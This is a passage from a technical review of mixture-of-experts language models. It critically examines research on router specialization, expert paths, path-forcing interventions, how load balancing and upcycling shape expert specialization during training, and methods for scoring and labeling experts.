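Ye and colleagues claim that routers in the middle layers hardly use surface features. They probed both the readable and unreadable parts for language, token ID and position in the text. In every layer of all six models, these features were mainly in the unreadable part. They were nearly absent from the readable part in the middle layers and more noticeable there in the first and last layers.

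For language, this agrees well with the U-shape that Bandarkar and colleagues found by a different method. For token ID, the evidence is mixed. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a network to identify a token from the experts it used in all 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b. The network was right 63% of the time, out of a vocabulary of about 200,000. The full sequence of experts therefore contains a lot of information about the token, but most of it could come from the first and last layers. They did not test the claim directly by having the network use only the middle layers.

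Antoine and colleagues showed that part of speech can also be predicted from the experts a token uses. This is easier to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' argument that the readable part represents function, because part of speech describes a word's function in a sentence. The prediction may also depend heavily on early layers. When Antoine and colleagues removed layers from their classifier's input, accuracy for three of the six models fell more without the first layers than without the last.

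The results from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fit the claim less well. In layer 14, two occurrences of the same token share an average of 5.2 experts, compared with 2.9 for two different tokens. A token may have the same function in most of these C programs, so the router could be responding to function rather than token identity. But the probes for token ID covered only the 100 most common tokens, and "nearly absent" is probably too strong for middle layers in general.

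### Following a token along its path

If each router uses different information, several layers together may sort tokens more finely than a single layer does. Ye and colleagues therefore study expert paths, the sequences of first-choice experts across layers. They followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some colons marked a type in computer code, as in "a: int", some introduced a list or explanation, and some separated hours from minutes, as in "09:30". The three kinds of colon took visibly different paths, although they all had the same token ID.

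This shows that context affects the path, but not which aspect of context matters, because code, instructions and schedules differ in many ways besides the role of the colon. Comparing colons with different roles within the same program would separate the effect of the role from the effect of the type of text.

The second demonstration uses about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens that took the same path through these nine layers often had related meanings:

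- "Exhibition", "Showcase" and the Chinese 展览 (exhibition)
- "overseas", 海外 (overseas) and 境外 (outside the border)
- "cholesterol", "sugar", 血脂 (blood lipids) and the Spanish "grasa" (fat)
- "Adidas", "McDonald" and 联想 (Lenovo)

Ye and colleagues conclude that experts are polysemantic while paths are monosemantic. To judge this, it helps to know how often tokens would share a path by chance. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are

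$$32^9 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{13}$$

possible paths. Ten million tokens form about $5 \times 10^{13}$ pairs. If every choice were independent and all experts equally popular, the expected number of pairs with the same path would be 5/3.5, or about 1.4. Only about three tokens in the whole collection would share a path with another token. Popular experts and related layers would raise this number, but groups of tokens with related meanings across three languages are clearly not a coincidence.

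The same calculation suggests another reason why the groups are so coherent. Two tokens share a path only if they have the same first choice nine times in a row, which usually requires very similar hidden states. Almost any method that divides tokens into groups this small would put similar tokens together. A single expert is the first choice for about 300,000 of the 10 million tokens if the load is even, and a group that large would probably look mixed under any method. It would be fairer to compare the paths with equally small groups from a single expert, such as the tokens that the router scores highest for that expert.

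Another experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this concern. They sorted hidden states into 32 clusters in each layer, without using the experts, and then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. They did this separately for the readable part, the unreadable part and the whole hidden state. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in all three cases, so coherence alone does not distinguish routing from clustering.

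The groups did differ in variety. Ten tokens from a group based on the readable part included 4.3 different token IDs on average, compared with 1.4 for the whole hidden state and 1.1 for the unreadable part. Most groups of the last two kinds just repeated one token. This difference is the best evidence that routing brings together different words with a common function. The evidence would be stronger with a control that used a different 32-dimensional part of the hidden state, because discarding detail alone might make groups more varied.

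It is also unclear how much of a text such groups can explain. In the 24-layer model that Gu and colleagues studied, 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different paths, so at least 5.3 million tokens, or about 74%, took a path that no other token took. The paths that Gu and colleagues found to mostly handle punctuation, people's names or verbs of speech were among the more frequent ones. Tokens are more likely to share a path when paths are shorter, so the nine-layer paths in gpt-oss-20b may cover more of the text. Ye and colleagues describe thousands of coherent groups, yet even 5,000 groups of 100 tokens each would make up only 5% of their collection.

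### Forcing a token onto another path

A path may correlate with meaning without affecting the model's output. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested this by forcing tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto chosen paths. In each layer, they added a constant to the router's score for the expert it most often ranked first on a set of example tokens. This puts that expert among the eight selected without changing the hidden state that the layer's experts receive. The inputs to later layers do change, because the new selection alters what the layer adds to the residual stream.

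Researchers routed colons that mark a type in Python code along the path through the experts that colons in clock times usually take. Digits then made up 79% of the characters the model wrote next, up from 9%, compared with 2% when the colons took a random path. Where the model would have written "List[int]", it now wrote strings such as "188108824081". The new path changed the format of the output, but the result was often not a valid time.

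Paths for topics had a weaker effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to neutral English prompts such as "Let me tell you about". English religious words became about seven times as likely as with a random path, but their total probability stayed below 1%. Repetition of the example tokens can't explain the increase, since those tokens were Chinese. A money path made money words 3.6 times as likely, yet they remained about 1% of the words in the generated text, no more than with a random path.

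The difference may arise because digits encourage more digits. To test this, Athmaram and colleagues forced the clock-time path on only some of the 12 tokens the model generated:

| Tokens on the clock-time path | Share of digits in the text |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| First only | 21% |
| First four | 60% |
| All after the fourth | 41% |
| All | 79% |

Forcing the first four tokens had most of the effect of forcing all 12, so a run of digits seems to sustain itself. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that topic words do not sustain themselves this way, but they did not test this.

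Of the nine topics, religion and money had strong effects, law had a weak one, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. The nature path made religious words more likely and nature words less likely. If paths generally represented topics, we would expect more of them to have an effect. The effects came mainly from the middle layers, where Bandarkar and colleagues also found the greatest differences between subjects.

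The intervention was also unusually strong, giving the target expert about 96% of the routing weight, while a first-choice expert normally gets about 42%. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 42% before rescaling, religious words were still 3.5 times as likely as without intervention, although the result for a second list of religious words was not statistically significant. At 12.5%, an equal share for each of the eight experts, the effect disappeared. Intervening on random experts did not reproduce the effect at any weight, so the choice of expert matters as well as its weight.

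Results from other models are less consistent. The religion path made religious words 3.2 times as likely as a random path did in Qwen1.5-MoE, but only 1.3 times as likely in OLMoE and 0.2 times as likely in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In OLMoE, the clock-time path raised the share of digits, from 4% to 28%, only when the researchers kept the total routing weight at its normal level.

Forcing a path shows what it can do, but the model may not depend on it in normal use. Athmaram and colleagues therefore removed one expert from a path at one layer when the router had selected it naturally. This did not reliably reduce the probability of religious words or clock times more than removing a comparable expert did. For clock times, the probability was already 99.98%, which left little room for a drop. One expert in one of 48 layers is a small part of a path, and other experts may compensate for its loss,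 so removing a whole path would be a better test.

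## When does specialization form in training, and what shapes it?

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models. The developers of OLMoE and OpenMoE also released checkpoints from pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, and these show how early a router settles on its choices. Muennighoff and colleagues measure this with router saturation, the average share of a token's experts at checkpoint $t$ that the final model also selects:

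$$\text{Router saturation}(t) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|\mathcal{E}_i^{(t)} \cap \mathcal{E}_i^{(T)}|}{k}$$

Here $M$ is the number of test tokens, $\mathcal{E}_i^{(t)}$ is the set of $k$ experts that the router selects for token $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ is the last checkpoint. Random routing in OLMoE would give 12.5%.

After 20 billion tokens, saturation on web text (the share of a token's final experts that the router already picks) had reached about 60% in the most settled layers, or 4.8 of eight experts. Muennighoff and colleagues call this 1% of pretraining, though 20 billion is closer to 0.4% of the model's 5.1 trillion tokens. After 40% of pretraining, saturation in these layers had reached about 80%, or 6.4 experts. Much of the routing was therefore settled very early, but they exaggerate in saying that the model "already uses the same 8 experts" at the first of these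 points.

The choice of highest-scoring expert settles more slowly than the choice of the top eight as a group, partly because a swap between first and second place changes the top expert but not the group.

Routing settles earlier in training in the later layers, and layer 0 is much slower than any other. This is surprising because hidden states in layer 0 reflect little more than the token ID, and one might expect a router to learn to sort by token ID first. Muennighoff and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suspect a link to a finding in the DeepSeekMoE paper that load balancing converges more slowly in the first layer. DeepSeekMoE therefore uses an ordinary feed-forward block there instead of experts.

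### Why routing locks in

The shares of "ed" and "an" are stable across OpenMoE's checkpoints, and Xue and colleagues conclude from this that the router probably learned its assignments around the warmup stage, at the very beginning of training. Their checkpoints are 200 billion tokens apart, too far to date the change so precisely, so OLMoE's early checkpoint is better evidence.

They also suggest a reason. Once a token usually goes to one expert, that expert learns to process it. Sending the token to an expert that has never processed it would raise the loss, so training pushes the token back to its usual expert. They did not test this inference, but it fits how gradients work in these models. The prediction loss trains only the experts that process a token, so an expert that doesn't receive the token cannot improve on it. An accidental preference early in training could therefore last.

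Both groups found little change in routing after fine-tuning, the shorter training on example conversations that turns a language model into an assistant. Their evidence is indirect. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE without load balancing and found that the distribution of tokens over experts stayed about the same. However, each expert's share could stay the same even if some tokens went to different experts than before.

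In OpenMoE, each expert has a fixed capacity, and tokens beyond that limit skip the expert. Conversations overload some experts because the router learned to balance load on a different kind of text, so many tokens late in a conversation are skipped. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only 58,000 conversations and found no significant change in how many tokens were skipped, which suggests that this fine-tuning did not adapt the router to conversations.

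### Neurons change inside stable experts

Experts may still be changing after the router has settled. Zhou and colleagues followed individual neurons through training, scoring each by the size of its contribution to the expert's weighted output in a given domain. They added up the neuron scores within each expert to get a score for that expert. Then they compared the rankings at different checkpoints using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

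| Ranking compared | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, consecutive checkpoints | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neurons, consecutive checkpoints | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Neurons, first and last checkpoints | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The neuron rankings change only slightly at each step, but the changes add up, and the final ranking is only modestly related to the first.

Two checks make it unlikely that the neurons' changes are mostly noise. Noise was a possible explanation because random fluctuations in an expert's many neurons partly cancel out, which usually makes the total steadier than its parts. Zhou and colleagues picked out cases in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts, yet the neuron correlation fell below 0.90. When they repeated the measurement on other texts, 209 of 240 such cases in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again. They also looked at the 1% of neurons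 in OLMoE whose importance changed most. For 89% of these, the change went in the same direction on both sets of texts, compared with the 50% expected from noise.

An expert can keep receiving mostly the same tokens during training while the most important neurons change. Even so, some division by domain appears early. After 20 billion tokens, the most important neurons already overlapped far more between two samples from the same domain than between samples from different domains, and this held for the rest of pretraining.

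Later training changes neurons and experts much less. Zhou and colleagues report median correlations above 0.99 for both across the post-training stages of OLMoE and Instella, another open model. Most of the remaining change comes in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, when the neuron correlation was 0.97 in OLMoE but only 0.85 in Instella, about as low as between two pretraining checkpoints of OpenMoE. Instella's expert correlation also fell, to 0.91.

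### Did Mixtral's experts start as copies?

If early preferences last, an expert's starting point may matter a lot. This idea underlies the most common explanation for Mixtral's nearly uniform routing across domains, that its developer, Mistral, upcycled it from the dense model Mistral 7B. Xue and colleagues proposed this based on a social media post, writing that Mixtral was "probably" made this way. Muennighoff and colleagues say that Mixtral "reportedly" used upcycling, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call it the likely cause of the weak specialization. None of them cites confirmation from Mistral.

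The mechanism is plausible. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) describes the standard recipe, which copies the dense model's feed-forward block into every expert and adds a new router. At first, all experts compute the same function $E(x)$. With Mixtral's routing weights, which sum to one, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E(x) = E(x)$$

whichever experts the router selects. The prediction loss therefore gives the router no reason to prefer one expert to another. The experts begin to differ only because the router happens to send them different tokens, and they start from a network that already handles every kind of text.

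Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a controlled test in *Drop-Upcycling*. They trained models with eight experts per layer, two of them active, on 500 billion tokens of Japanese, English and code. One model started from random weights and another from identical copies of a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters. A third used their method, which starts from copies but replaces a random half of each expert's feed-forward parameters with random values.

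The model trained from scratch and the partly randomized one both developed experts that favored Japanese, English or code. The model that started from plain copies did not divide the text this way. With one form of load balancing, it always selected the same two experts in every layer and hardly used most of the others. Balancing each layer separately reduced this collapse.

These results support the upcycling hypothesis. The problem seems to be that the copies are identical, because the partly randomized model also inherited much of a trained network, yet its experts specialized. However, the test provides little evidence about specialization by subject, because Japanese, English and code differ greatly in their token IDs. It also doesn't show that weak specialization makes a model worse. The model made from plain copies averaged 37.4 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 34.5 for the one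 trained from scratch, which had no earlier training to build on. The partly randomized model did best, at 40.3.

Other comparisons measure only performance. Muennighoff and colleagues upcycled a dense model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, and a model trained from scratch caught up with it after about 500 billion. They think limited specialization explains this, but they did not measure it in either model. *Skywork-MoE* (2024) tested replacing the identical copies with versions of the dense model that had first trained separately to become more specialized. After 90 billion tokens, this had lowered the loss by less than 0.01, and the advantage was shrinking. *Marco-MoE* (2026) assumes the problem exists. It cuts the dense block into slices, so that each expert starts with different neurons, and also randomizes part of the weights.

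Upcycling can't be the only cause of weak specialization. In *ReMoE*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024) trained a small model from scratch on The Pile, with eight experts per layer and an ordinary router that picks one expert per token. Most of the experts received roughly equal shares of the tokens from arXiv, books, code and three other sources. They then trained a second model on the same data with the same number of experts, but with a router that can activate a varying number of experts per token. In this model, one expert in a middle layer received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange, and far fewer from the other sources. The routing method can therefore affect specialization even when no expert starts as a copy.

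### How balancing can erase domains

Load balancing offers another explanation. Some balancing is necessary, because a router without it tends to use only a few experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues turned it off in a test, the first layer initially sent every token to one expert, later brought in a second, and left the rest practically unused. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term that training minimizes along with the prediction loss:

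$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

For a group of tokens, $f_i$ is the fraction that the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability it gives that expert. If each token uses one expert and both tokens and probability are spread evenly, the loss is 1. It rises when the same experts get a large share of both.

The effect on specialization depends on which tokens are in the group. For example, a layer with four experts might send code only to experts 1 and 2 and prose only to experts 3 and 4, with the routing probabilities divided the same way.

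| Tokens in the group | Share of each expert | Balancing loss |
|---|---|---|
| One text of code | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 2 |
| One text of prose | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 2 |
| Both texts together | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 |

The router is the same in every row. If training computes the loss separately for each text, the loss penalizes this division of labor and pushes the router to spread code across all four experts. There is no penalty if training computes the loss for both texts together.

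Experts can still specialize by token under strict balancing, which requires the router to use all experts evenly within each text. Nearly every text contains commas, articles and verbs, so the router can give each of these its own expert and still meet that requirement. Strict balancing would thus produce the pattern that researchers found in several models, where experts have clear preferences for tokens and weak ones for domains.

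Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that common training software computes the loss in the strict way. It splits each batch into micro-batches for different processors and balances each one separately. A micro-batch contains only a few sequences, often from a single source. Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to 43 billion parameters using both this method and one that adds up the expert counts over the whole batch, or a large part of it, before computing the loss.

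With micro-batch balancing, the experts' shares of English literature were nearly equal. A few experts had somewhat higher shares of code or mathematics, but none exceeded 15%. With balancing over the whole batch, many experts had shares of mathematics above 20%, and the model predicted text better.

A larger group contains both more tokens and more varied ones. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues balanced over a random sample of tokens, the size of a micro-batch, drawn from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.04 with both this sample and the whole batch, compared with 8.17 for ordinary micro-batches, so variety accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Weakening the micro-batch balancing loss to an eighth of its strength barely helped.

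Chinese law, Chinese literature and general Chinese instructions used many of the same experts, which hardly overlapped with those used for code. This looks like a division by language or vocabulary, not necessarily by subject. The study did not compare the same token across domains.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that micro-batch balancing partly explains why earlier researchers found so little domain specialization, including in Mixtral. Upcycling is another possible explanation, and both may be true. Neither explanation is based on records of how Mistral trained Mixtral.

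The same study provides more evidence that routing becomes fixed early. The researchers started training a model with groups of two sequences and switched to groups of 512 partway through.

| Balancing group | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 sequences throughout | 7.383 |
| Switch to 512 after 50% of training | 7.322 |
| Switch to 512 after 30% | 7.297 |
| Switch to 512 after 10% | 7.283 |
| 512 sequences throughout | 7.199 |

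Even the switch after 10% of training closed only about half of the gap. This result would be expected if the router develops routing patterns in the first tenth of training that later training can't fully undo, although perplexity doesn't measure specialization.

### Why balance makes a router ignore what tokens share

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a theoretical reason for the effect of small groups. Their Proposition 2 treats each hidden state in a group as the sum of a part $\mu$ that all the tokens share and a part $\xi_i$ that is particular to the token. The particular parts average out to about zero, so the average scores are

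$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} W_r(\mu + \xi_i) \approx W_r\,\mu$$

To spread tokens evenly, the router has to make these average scores nearly equal for all experts. The part that the tokens in a group share then adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it doesn't affect which experts are selected. The proof uses a simplified balancing loss and assumes that the scores are small. In actual training, the prediction loss can work against balancing, so the shared part should lose only some of its effect on selection.

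If a group consists entirely of Python code, balancing it discourages the router from using the fact that its tokens are Python, which a code expert would depend on. In a mixed group, this information varies between tokens, so the router can still use it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick emphasize a related problem: what the tokens share keeps changing from one small group to the next, which prevents the router from finding informative directions. They present this only as a possible explanation for the results of Qiu and colleagues and did not train models to test it.

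Their evidence from finished models is mixed. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with a balancing loss. Its hidden states become more alike with depth, but its router's scores do not, because the router is largely insensitive to the direction the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini's developers did not use such a loss, and its router shows no sign of this insensitivity. But its hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so the insensitivity would be less useful there. The two models were also trained with different algorithms.

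### The group matters more than the method

DeepSeek-V3 mostly replaces the auxiliary loss with an adjustable number added to each expert's score when the router selects experts. This number changes according to how often the router picks that expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite DeepSeek-V3's expert loads as an example of texts from different domains activating markedly different experts, but this pattern may not be due to the reduced reliance on the auxiliary loss.

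However, DeepSeek's method counts expert use over the whole batch at each training step. When its developers compared it with an auxiliary loss that also covered the whole batch, the two gave similar results, as Qiu and colleagues note. Their own experiments separate the method from the size of the group:

| Balancing method | Perplexity with 4 sequences | Perplexity with 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|
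| Auxiliary loss | 8.167 | 8.038 |
| Adjustable scores, no auxiliary loss | 8.521 | 8.080 |

With small groups, removing the auxiliary loss made the model worse. With large ones, it made little difference.

Falke and colleagues at Amazon tested the same question more systematically and measured specialization directly. They trained 98 small models on their mix of eight Wikipedias in different scripts, varying the balancing method, its strength and the number of sequences in each group. Each model had one layer with 32 experts, four of them active, so every language could have four experts of its own. Routing purity, described earlier, measures how close a model came to this.

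Models balanced on each sequence separately could reach higher purity only if the router used its experts less evenly, while models balanced over larger groups of sequences achieved both high purity and even use. All four balancing methods worked well when the groups were large enough. Purity stopped changing after 25–30% of training, another sign that specialization forms early.

The design makes specialization unusually easy, because languages in different scripts have few tokens in common. The experiment shows that small groups can prevent experts from dividing text even when the division is obvious, but it doesn't show that large groups produce experts for subjects such as biology. Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on an ordinary data mix. Larger groups again lowered the loss, most on specialized texts such as mathematics. They attribute this improvement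 to better specialization, but did not measure purity in these models.

In their small models, the researchers also limited expert capacity by making experts skip tokens above a fixed number. Purity fell, and it fell further as the limit became stricter. An expert for Thai needs to process many tokens at once whenever a Thai text comes up, and a strict limit prevents this. OpenMoE has such a limit and OLMoE does not, which may help explain why OpenMoE's experts show only slight preferences among domains even though none of them started as a copy.

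## What does an expert do with the tokens it receives?

An expert can receive a token and still add almost nothing to the token's hidden state. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) separates three factors: how often the router selects an expert, how much weight it gives the expert, and how strong the expert's output is. Selection counts capture only the first, and *REAP the Experts* (2025) notes that they effectively treat all selected experts as equal contributors. It instead averages $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$, the router weight times the size of the expert's output, over only the tokens the expert receives, so a rarely used expert with strong outputs can still get a high score.

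The size of an expert's contribution varies greatly between layers. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues found that removing one active expert moves the hidden state 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. They also removed seven of a token's eight experts, leaving only the one with the lowest routing weight. In the five layers they tested between 0 and 9, this raised the average loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to a 9% rise in perplexity. In the last layer, it raised the average loss by 0.431, or 54% in perplexity. A minority of tokens accounted for most of that increase, and the median token's loss rose by less than 0.02.

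The size of an expert's output is still an imperfect guide to its effect, because experts' outputs can reinforce or cancel one another. *RAZOR* (2026) gives an example with three equally weighted experts that each output one number. The layer returns the average of the three numbers, or of the remaining two if one expert is deleted.

| Outputs | All three | Without the first | Without the second | Without the third |
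|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 10 | 7 | 6.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 8, 3, −10 | 0.33 | −3.5 | −1 | 5.5 |

The sizes are the same in both rows, but the safest expert to delete is the first in one row and the second in the other.

Selection counts can still help engineers decide which experts to delete from a model. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) found that this worked well in several models. Engmann and colleagues suggest that such methods work because early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts to delete is harmless.

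### Labels written by a language model

Herbst and colleagues tried to describe in words what each expert contributes. They had found that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary feed-forward blocks, and reasoned that whole experts might be simple enough to label. They ran 2 million tokens of The Pile through each model in excerpts of 32 tokens, and scored each excerpt $s$ by the expert's largest contribution to any token in it:

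$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

For each expert, the researchers kept the 40 highest-scoring excerpts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read 20 of them, with the expert's tokens marked, and the next tokens that the expert's output promoted most at its peaks. It then wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. To test the label, Gemini, in a separate role, read 10 of the remaining excerpts and 10 from other experts in the layer, and judged which ones fit the label.

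The researchers did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, more than 1,000 experts in all. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of accepted excerpts that really belong to the expert) and recall (the share of the expert's excerpts that the scorer accepts):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

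Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. A scorer that accepted all 20 excerpts would get 0.67, so these results are good but less impressive than they would be if guessing scored zero.

The labels also describe only an expert's strongest contributions. An OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens if the load is even, but its label is based on 20 of these peaks and tested on 10 more. A label could score perfectly without describing what the expert usually does.

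Some labels failed because they were too narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer contributes most just before verbs such as "pull", "call" and "raise". A few examples contained words like "defeat" and "prevail", so Gemini labeled it an expert in verbs of achievement. The scorer then accepted only one of the expert's ten excerpts, for an F1 score of 0.18. Other labels are too vague to tell experts apart. In layer 1 of OLMoE, many are variations on "middle parts of names and technical terms".

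This kind of evidence also has a more general problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. Labels for the random models' latents often scored about as well as labels for the trained models' latents. Language already has patterns that a random network can pass on, such as the recurrence of a particular token. Herbst and colleagues cite this result as a limitation of sparse autoencoders, but it also concerns their own labeling method. Labeling the experts of an untrained model would show how much training contributes to the scores.

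### Do the labels predict anything new?

Herbst and colleagues also tested the labels on new text. They chose 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 test cases per expert from the label alone. In each case, the expert should be active at a trigger word and make a target word more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

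They then ranked all experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target's score. This method, direct logit attribution, works like the logit lens but for one chosen word. In most cases, the labeled expert ranked first or among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the labeled expert out 80% of the time.

These results are good evidence that the labels predict where the router uses an expert, but weaker evidence about what the expert contributes. OLMoE selects eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The 80% figure is also close to chance, since a router that used all experts equally would leave each one out 87.5% of the time. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they did not remove any experts, so the test does not show that the model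 needs them to predict the target.

### Experts as specialists in narrow tasks

From the labels, Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are neither broad domain specialists nor simple token processors, but specialists in fine-grained tasks. These are some of their examples:

| Model and layer | Expert | What it appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | 57 | Continues chemical and biological terms after parts such as "-amine" |
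| OLMoE, layer 4 | 3 | Continues patent and legal text |
| OLMoE, layer 14 | 59 | Completes terms from role-playing games |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | 17 | Closes brackets in LaTeX |
| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15 | 0 | Continues phrases after "and" or "or" |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | 12 | Completes names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

The bracket expert best illustrates the claim. It contributes most in dense mathematical notation, especially at single-letter symbols such as "C" and "k", and it promotes closing braces. Its role is to keep the notation well formed, which the label "mathematics expert" would miss. But "task" is a loose category here, since it covers an operation (closing brackets), narrow subjects (patents and role-playing games), and something close to token-level specialization (chemical suffixes).

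To check the pattern without relying on labels, Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. One of the 5,000, for example, contains "bee" and "honey". They then compared an expert's distribution over clusters, $P$, with the layer average, $Q$:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

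$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with base-2 logarithms. The score is 0 if the expert's distribution matches the layer average and 1 if the two distributions share no clusters. Each expert has two scores, one for the tokens it receives and one for the tokens its output promotes.

| OLMoE expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
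|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives a nearly average mix of tokens but promotes an unusual one, so it would look like a generalist from routing counts alone. The name expert has the opposite profile. An expert would score 0.35 if about 55% of the tokens it promoted came from clusters that the rest of the layer never used and the others matched the layer average. So the bracket expert has a clear specialty, but it may well do other things too.

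The same probably applies to the role-playing expert, which Herbst and colleagues describe as dedicated to a single topic. If tokens were spread evenly across the experts, it would process one in eight tokens of The Pile. Even a tenth of that would probably be more text than The Pile contains about role-playing games.

In OLMoE, experts' specialization in the tokens they receive rises in the early layers and then rises more strongly in the middle layers. Their specialization in the tokens they promote rises sharply in the late layers, and it is much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this difference as strong evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains.

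The difference is less informative than they suggest, because finer clusters tend to raise the score of any specialized expert. Suppose a layer promotes "}", "]", "dog" and "cat" equally often, while one expert promotes only the two brackets. If each token has its own cluster, the expert scores 0.31. If "}" shares a cluster with "dog" and "]" shares one with "cat", it scores 0. The coarse clusters also don't correspond well to subjects. One of the 10 consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl", and one of the 50 consists of three-digit numbers. A biology expert could promote tokens from many such clusters and get a low score, so the test doesn't rule out domain experts.

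### Splitting a feature among experts

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each expert contributes to each of about a million features, rather than labeling experts by their strongest outputs. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and selects 8 of 128 experts per token. Lasy and colleagues had instead applied autoencoders to hidden states to predict routing.

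The method works because a layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs. If $w$ is the row of the encoder matrix for an active latent and $b$ is its bias, the latent's strength is

$$z = w \cdot \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x) + b = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,\big(w \cdot E_i(x)\big) + b$$

Each term in the second sum belongs to one expert, so the split is exact. Here is an invented example with three experts and a bias of −0.1:

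| Expert | Routing weight | $w \cdot E_i(x)$ | Contribution | Share of positive contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 36% |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 64% |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0% |

The contributions and the bias add up to 2.5, the latent's strength. Expert B supplies most of it, although the router gives expert A more weight. Zhuo and colleagues calculate shares from the positive contributions only. They can't observe negative contributions that are strong enough to switch a latent off, so including the remaining negative ones would bias the shares. At layer 30, this exclusion sets an average of 1.3 of the eight experts' contributions to zero.

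In that layer, the largest routing weight averages 23%, while the expert that contributes most to an active latent supplies 51% on average. Part of this gap comes from selecting the largest contribution. If every way of dividing a total among eight experts were equally likely, the largest share would average 34%. The top contributor can also differ from token to token, so the 51% figure alone does not show that particular experts specialize in particular features.

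Zhuo and colleagues therefore averaged each expert's share over all of a latent's activations in 1.5 billion tokens. They call an expert dominant for a latent if its average share is at least 20%. At layer 30, 62.1% of latents have exactly one dominant expert, 23.0% have two, and 13.6% have none. The results for layers 4 and 46 are similar. If all 128 experts contributed equally, each one's share would be less than 1%, so this is strong evidence that certain experts regularly drive certain features.

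However, 20% is a low threshold for saying that an expert "dominates" a latent. If one expert supplies 21% of a latent's activation and no other expert reaches 20%, the latent counts as having one dominant expert, even though other experts supply 79%. The average also hides differences between contexts. An expert that supplies all of the activation one time in five gets the same score as one that supplies a fifth of it every time. Activations barely above zero also count as much as strong ones.

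Zhuo and colleagues also report that the sets of latents dominated by different experts hardly overlap. This largely follows from the previous result, because a latent with only one dominant expert can belong to only one set.

### Java, geometry and eleven domains

To find out what the sets contain, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 latents from each expert's set at layer 30. They had GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, describe each latent based on passages that activated it and the tokens it promoted or suppressed. They then turned the descriptions for each expert into a word cloud.

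A latent's description can reveal themes that the expert's tokens do not. For example, one latent is active at the "<=" sign in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. The latent's description identifies the algorithm, but a list of the expert's tokens would contain only the sign.

For four experts, GPT-5.5 also judged how many of the descriptions fit the main theme:

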